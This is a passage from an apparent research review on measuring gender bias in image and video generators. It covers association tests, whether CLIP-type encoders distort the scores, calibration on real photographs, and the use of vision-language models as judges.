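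Association tests have a clear advantage for pictures without people, such as flowers and insects, where the students' choices support T2IAT's result. Their advantage for pictures of people is harder to establish. Ghosh and Caliskan found a similarity of 0.41 for nonbinary people, a result the usual counts don't provide, without deciding who looks nonbinary. But anything unusual about the pictures for that prompt, such as dyed hair or bright make-up, would also lower the similarity, so the number could reflect a stereotype of nonbinary people as much as their absence from the pictures of "a person".

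VEAT also found that Sora's videos of women were closer to pleasant videos than its videos of men were (d = 1.07). Counting women could not show this, but Sun and colleagues did not ask viewers whether the women looked more pleasant. The pleasant videos came from words such as "caress" and "friend", and the unpleasant ones from words such as "murder" and "abuse". If Sora mostly showed women for the pleasant words, videos of women would score as more pleasant partly because the pleasant videos also show women. Counting the men and women in the pleasant and unpleasant videos would be an easy check.

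Association tests and counts can both miss striking differences in how a generator portrays women. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed that Stable Diffusion was blocking some pictures of women as possibly unsafe, so they ran a detector for sexualized images. It gave pictures of Venezuelan women an average score of 0.77 and pictures of British women 0.16. A count would have missed this difference because it would have recorded women in both sets. An embedding might contain the difference, but their comparisons of "person" with "man" and "woman" had not revealed it.

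None of these studies found a case in which the association score and the count disagreed about gender while viewers agreed with the score. Such a case would be the best evidence for association tests, and an experiment could look for one.

The clothing explanation is easier to test. An auditor could edit the same videos to replace the doctors' white coats with plain shirts. If the coats caused the error, the scores against plain faces should rise by about the same amount for men and women, while the scores against male and female doctors should hardly change.

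An auditor could test whether association scores add anything to counts by generating pictures for about 50 neutral prompts and their gendered versions, keeping only the gendered pictures that show the right gender. One group of viewers would label the people in the neutral pictures, which would give the share of men. A second group would see the neutral pictures with the people blacked out and judge whether each setting looked more like those in the "man" or the "woman" versions. With 50 prompts, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4 between the association scores and the second group's choices, after allowing for the share of men. If the scores predicted those choices no better than the share of men did, auditors who want to know about gendered settings could stop using the scores.

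## Whether the score measures the generator or the encoder

An association score depends on both the generator that draws the pictures and the encoder that compares them. Researchers who use these scores disagree about how much the encoder distorts the result. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of T2IAT that CLIP's image encoder may add its own biases. Mandal and colleagues argued in 2024 that measuring with CLIP "eliminates the risk of introducing external bias", because both generators they tested use CLIP. A year earlier, Ghosh and Caliskan had made a milder version of this argument. They accepted that CLIP's embeddings are biased, but considered them appropriate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 because that generator uses the same embeddings.

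### An empty kitchen with a gender score

In this invented example, an encoder describes each picture with three numbers: how much it looks like a kitchen, how much it looks like a portrait, and where it lies between women (negative) and men (positive). A man in the picture adds 0.3 to the third number, and a woman subtracts 0.3. The encoder has also learned from captions to associate kitchens with women, so a kitchen subtracts 0.1 even with nobody in it.

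| Picture | Embedding | Similarity to the empty kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | (1, 0, −0.1) | – |
| Portrait of a man | (0, 1, 0.3) | −0.029 |
| Portrait of a woman | (0, 1, −0.3) | 0.029 |
| Man in a kitchen | (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.956 |
| Woman in a kitchen | (1, 0, −0.4) | 0.961 |

The empty kitchen scores about −0.057 against the portraits, a lean towards women twice as large as the difference T2IAT found between careers and families. It scores only −0.005 against the people in kitchens, because all three kitchen pictures share the −0.1, which nearly cancels out. Matched prompts therefore protect fairly well against this error, as they do against the effect of the doctors' white coats.

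Even with matched prompts, the encoder can change the score. Suppose it links kitchens with women so closely that adding a woman subtracts only 0.1 instead of 0.3. The picture of a woman in a kitchen is then at (1, 0, −0.2), its similarity to the empty kitchen rises to 0.995, and the kitchen's score becomes −0.039, although no picture has changed.

A score that measures the encoder is a finding if the auditor is studying the encoder, as Steed and Caliskan were. It also matters to a company that searches its stock pictures with CLIP. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares associations inside such encoders with the results of searches that use them. It reports that the bias carries over, but does not claim to have fully established causation.

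If any photograph of a kitchen would get the same score, the score is an artefact of the encoder, not a finding about the generator. It is a finding about the generator if the generator draws steel restaurant kitchens for "a man cooking", flowered home kitchens for "a woman cooking", and a kitchen with flowers for "a person cooking". A viewer could see that difference without CLIP. The case is harder if the generator draws kitchens for most family prompts and for no career prompts. The images do contain kitchens, but the encoder or the viewer supplies their link with women. An auditor can report how many kitchens there are and let readers judge the link.

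Encoders differ in how they place pictures without people. *SigLIP 2* (2025), a report on an encoder of the same general type as CLIP, reports how often an encoder puts random objects, such as cars, closer to "men" than to "women". One version of the original SigLIP did so more than 85% of the time, compared with about 57% for SigLIP 2 at the same size, where 50% would be neutral. An auditor who switched from the older encoder to the newer one could remove much of a male lean in the score without changing the pictures.

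In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) used pictures of the same kitchen with nobody in it, with a man, with a woman, and with both. They measured gender associations inside vision-language models by finding the gendered words closest to each patch of a picture. The empty kitchen scored close to zero, and ten pictures without people averaged 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1. So the artefact isn't inevitable, though ten pictures are few, and this method differs from comparing whole pictures with CLIP. The models did respond to other cues. For example, changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink substantially reduced the male association.

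### Whether sharing CLIP removes the problem

Mandal and colleagues' argument requires that the score be computed with the same encoder the generator uses. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to read the prompt, but a comparison of finished pictures uses CLIP's image encoder. If the image encoder links kitchens with women, that link can't have influenced the picture, because Stable Diffusion doesn't use the image encoder to generate it. DALL-E 2 fits the argument better because it uses CLIP image embeddings to turn the prompt into a picture.

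The encoder versions also differ. Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes prompts with OpenCLIP's ViT-H, but Ghosh and Caliskan describe the generator as using ViT-L/14, the encoder of version 1. Their premise about shared embeddings is therefore doubtful for the version they tested. Mandal and colleagues averaged over several CLIP image encoders (they say five but list six), none of which is ViT-H.

Even if the generator and the test used the same encoder, the encoder's errors would remain, and the test could miss them. If CLIP's text encoder leads the generator to draw kitchens for prompts about women, and its image encoder then associates every kitchen with women, the auditor can't tell how much of the score comes from the pictures rather than the encoder.

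The argument does hold for one part of Mandal and colleagues' method, the text–text score. This score tests a component that the generator uses, provided the auditor runs the same version.

### What CLIP-type encoders associate with men and women

The largest comparison of CLIP models supports Wang and colleagues' worry. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 association tests on each of 131 models. About 79% of the 3,406 effect sizes were in the same direction as people's results in comparable tests.

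Effect sizes depended most on the training data. The baseline was CC12M, a collection whose makers replaced names with "person". Compared with that baseline, effect sizes were 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's data, 0.33 higher for those trained on LAION's, and 0.61 higher for those trained on a collection that a neural network had filtered for quality. Architecture, number of parameters and amount of data had no significant effect.

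This weakens the case for Mandal and colleagues' average. OpenAI trained all six encoders, so averaging them evens out differences in architecture, which matter little, but keeps whatever the training data contributed. The mismatch between OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-trained encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 may matter less than it seems, since the two data sources have similar coefficients. But these coefficients combine tests of flowers, instruments, race, age and gender, so they can be similar even if the results for gender differ.

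For gender, Ghate and colleagues tested only pleasantness, not careers, science or crime. In two of the four combinations of pictures and text, models that did better on ordinary image tasks tended to associate men more strongly with pleasantness (r = −0.51 and −0.27, where a positive bias score means that women are more strongly associated with pleasantness). Upgrading to a more capable encoder may therefore change an audit's gender result too. For age, pleasantness was more strongly associated with older people in pictures and with younger people in text.

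*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. It compared portraits with captions about crime and the character traits of communion ("a trustworthy person") and agency ("a powerful person"). Its skew measure is 0 if men and women have equal scores, and 1 if one group's score is twice the other's.

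The paper concludes that every multilingual model has a stronger gender bias than its English-only baseline, but its tables contradict this. The text gives NLLB-CLIP a gender skew for crime of 2.58 in English, eleven times the 0.23 of a standard CLIP, but the detailed table lists 2.58 as the model's race skew for crime and 0.07 as its gender skew. A smaller standard CLIP with the same type of image encoder as NLLB-CLIP has a gender skew of 1.19, higher than that of all three multilingual models on the same faces. Both standard CLIPs also have gender figures that are identical across two different collections of faces, with six matches in all, which suggests a copying error.

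The skew ignores sign, so even correct figures wouldn't show whether an encoder links crime with men or with women. The evidence on direction comes from the LAION-400M study, in which nearly every crime word leaned towards men. Al Sahili and colleagues' design does show that a score comparing pictures with words can change while the picture embeddings stay the same, because NLLB-CLIP keeps CLIP's image encoder frozen and replaces only the text encoder. T2IAT's image scores avoid this because they compare pictures with pictures.

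### Generators that read prompts with a language model

Newer generators give the shared-encoder argument little support. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that encodes prompts with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the generator trains. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar design with the newer Qwen3-VL. *i1* (2026), which presents an open recipe for building image generators, compares Qwen3-VL with T5Gemma, a family of language models, and finds that the T5Gemma models perform better.

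So Dai and colleagues were using an outside model when they scored Qwen-Image's pictures with CLIP. Mandal and colleagues warn that an outside model may bring its own bias into an audit. Their warning is about models that answer questions about pictures, but it applies to CLIP here too.

Their argument also implies that Qwen-Image-2.0 should be measured with Qwen3-VL, because the generator already contains it. But any stereotype in Qwen3-VL could then affect both the picture and its score.

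CLIP-type encoders still influence Qwen-Image indirectly. The Qwen team used Chinese CLIP and SigLIP 2 to discard training pictures that didn't match their captions. If such a filter rates a man as a poor match for "nurse", it will remove pictures of male nurses from the training data. The report includes no test of this, but Ghate and colleagues' result for data filtered by a neural network is a reason to run one. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5-VL's image encoder also began with CLIP-style training. None of this means that the generator contains OpenAI's CLIP.

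For closed models such as GPT Image 2, outsiders can't run the prompt encoder. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that separating the stages of a generator requires access to its weights. An auditor can still apply T2IAT to the finished pictures, but then has to show that the chosen encoder is suitable for measuring the generator's bias.

### Repeating the test with other encoders

The easiest check is to repeat the comparison with encoders trained in different ways. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they compared neutral pictures with their masculine and feminine versions. Besides CLIP, they used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and DINO, which was trained on pictures without captions or labels. The table shows, for one set of captions, how much closer the neutral pictures were to the masculine versions than to the feminine ones.

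| Stable Diffusion version | ResNet-50 | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.033 |
| 2.0 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 2.1 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.039 |

All nine differences are in the same direction. DINO can't have learned to associate anything with men from captions, so CLIP's training on captions doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues also compared the generator's internal representation just before it becomes a picture, which involves no outside encoder, and found a difference in the same direction in all three versions (0.023 to 0.028).

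The encoders' results differ more in size than in direction. DINO's differences are about twice as large as CLIP's. Version 2.1 scores furthest towards men with DINO, but version 2.0 does with CLIP and ResNet-50. The versions' scores differ by only a few thousandths, which could be chance. An auditor therefore needs stronger evidence to say which generator is more biased than to give only the direction of the bias.

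Agreement between encoders is also weaker evidence if they share a bias. Steed and Caliskan found gender associations in encoders trained without captions or labels, so DINO may have some too. Ghate and colleagues' results suggest choosing encoders trained on different data, since varying only the architecture adds little.

Auditors could also use an encoder whose developers have reduced its bias. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) tested a method of balancing the training data. Fine-tuning worked well against a general preference for one gender, but less well against associations, such as those between gender and occupation. An encoder with almost no general preference for men could therefore still associate kitchens with women.

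### Calibrating on real photographs

Calibration is a more direct check on the kitchen scores. The auditor collects photographs of empty kitchens, scores them against the same comparison pictures, and subtracts their average score from that of the generated kitchens. If the photographs average −0.057 and the generated kitchens −0.090, only the remaining −0.033 can be attributed to the generator. If the scores varied as much as those in T2IAT's career and family test, a baseline from a hundred photographs would have a margin of error of about 0.008. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Mandal and colleagues made this check. It would be imperfect, because the artificial look of generated pictures, as well as their content, may affect the encoder's output.

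Photographs of people are harder to use, because the people's surroundings already differ by gender. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) blacked out the people in four photo collections and trained a classifier to guess their gender from what was left. It was right 58% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only a list of detected objects was right 71% to 81% of the time.

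Hirota and colleagues then hid a tenth of the objects and measured gender bias in CLIP's image searches again. For one common version of CLIP, the bias score changed by an average of 16.6% of its original value. They doubt that anyone can build a collection free of such patterns, so they recommend publishing this sensitivity next to the bias score.

Their advice needs some adapting for generators, because a handbag that the generator draws only with women is part of its bias, as the extra smiles were. Hiding objects shows how much the score depends on them, but the auditor still has to check whether the generator distributes them unevenly between men and women.

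Another control guards only against chance. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses male and female faces as the comparison pictures, then swaps their gender labels to estimate how large a score could arise without any real gender pattern. This wouldn't detect the kitchen artefact, because the encoder really does link kitchens with women, and that link would pass the test as easily as a bias in the generator would.

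### Using a vision-language model as judge

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture directly, but its answers depend on how the auditor asks. Marin-Llobet and colleagues generated 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations and had a person remove any with visible signs of gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four models they tested almost never mentioned gender. When told to guess male or female in one word, the four models labeled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

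Suppose a generator draws 40 men, 40 women and 20 figures whose gender isn't visible for "a hairdresser". If the judge has to label every figure a man or a woman, and labels 90% of the unclear figures men, it will report 58 men and 42 women. If it can answer "unclear", and does so for those 20 figures, it will report 40 men and 40 women.

The models' internal associations also differed from their answers. Some models internally associated babysitters more with women but still answered "male". An auditor who examines a judge's internal activity may therefore reach a different conclusion from one who reads its answers, even with the same model and pictures.

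### Why counts share the problem

A program that counts men and women can make the kitchen error too, because if CLIP has to choose between "man" and "woman", it will choose one even for an empty room. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, three of the seven detectors were CLIP or variants of it. Plain CLIP labels clear pictures well, but its bias scores were about seven times as far from the hand-labeled ones as FairFace's. Other classifiers come from the same family, such as the fine-tuned SigLIP that Girrbach and colleagues used to label the people in LAION-400M.

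But a count can leave out the pictures that are hardest to label. The face check that Lyu and colleagues ran before CLIP removed about 83% of the pictures that people couldn't label. Using the same check in an association test would remove pictures without faces, which the test was designed to include. People can also check a classifier's label by looking at the face, but they can't look at a picture of an empty kitchen and tell whether its score should be −0.057.
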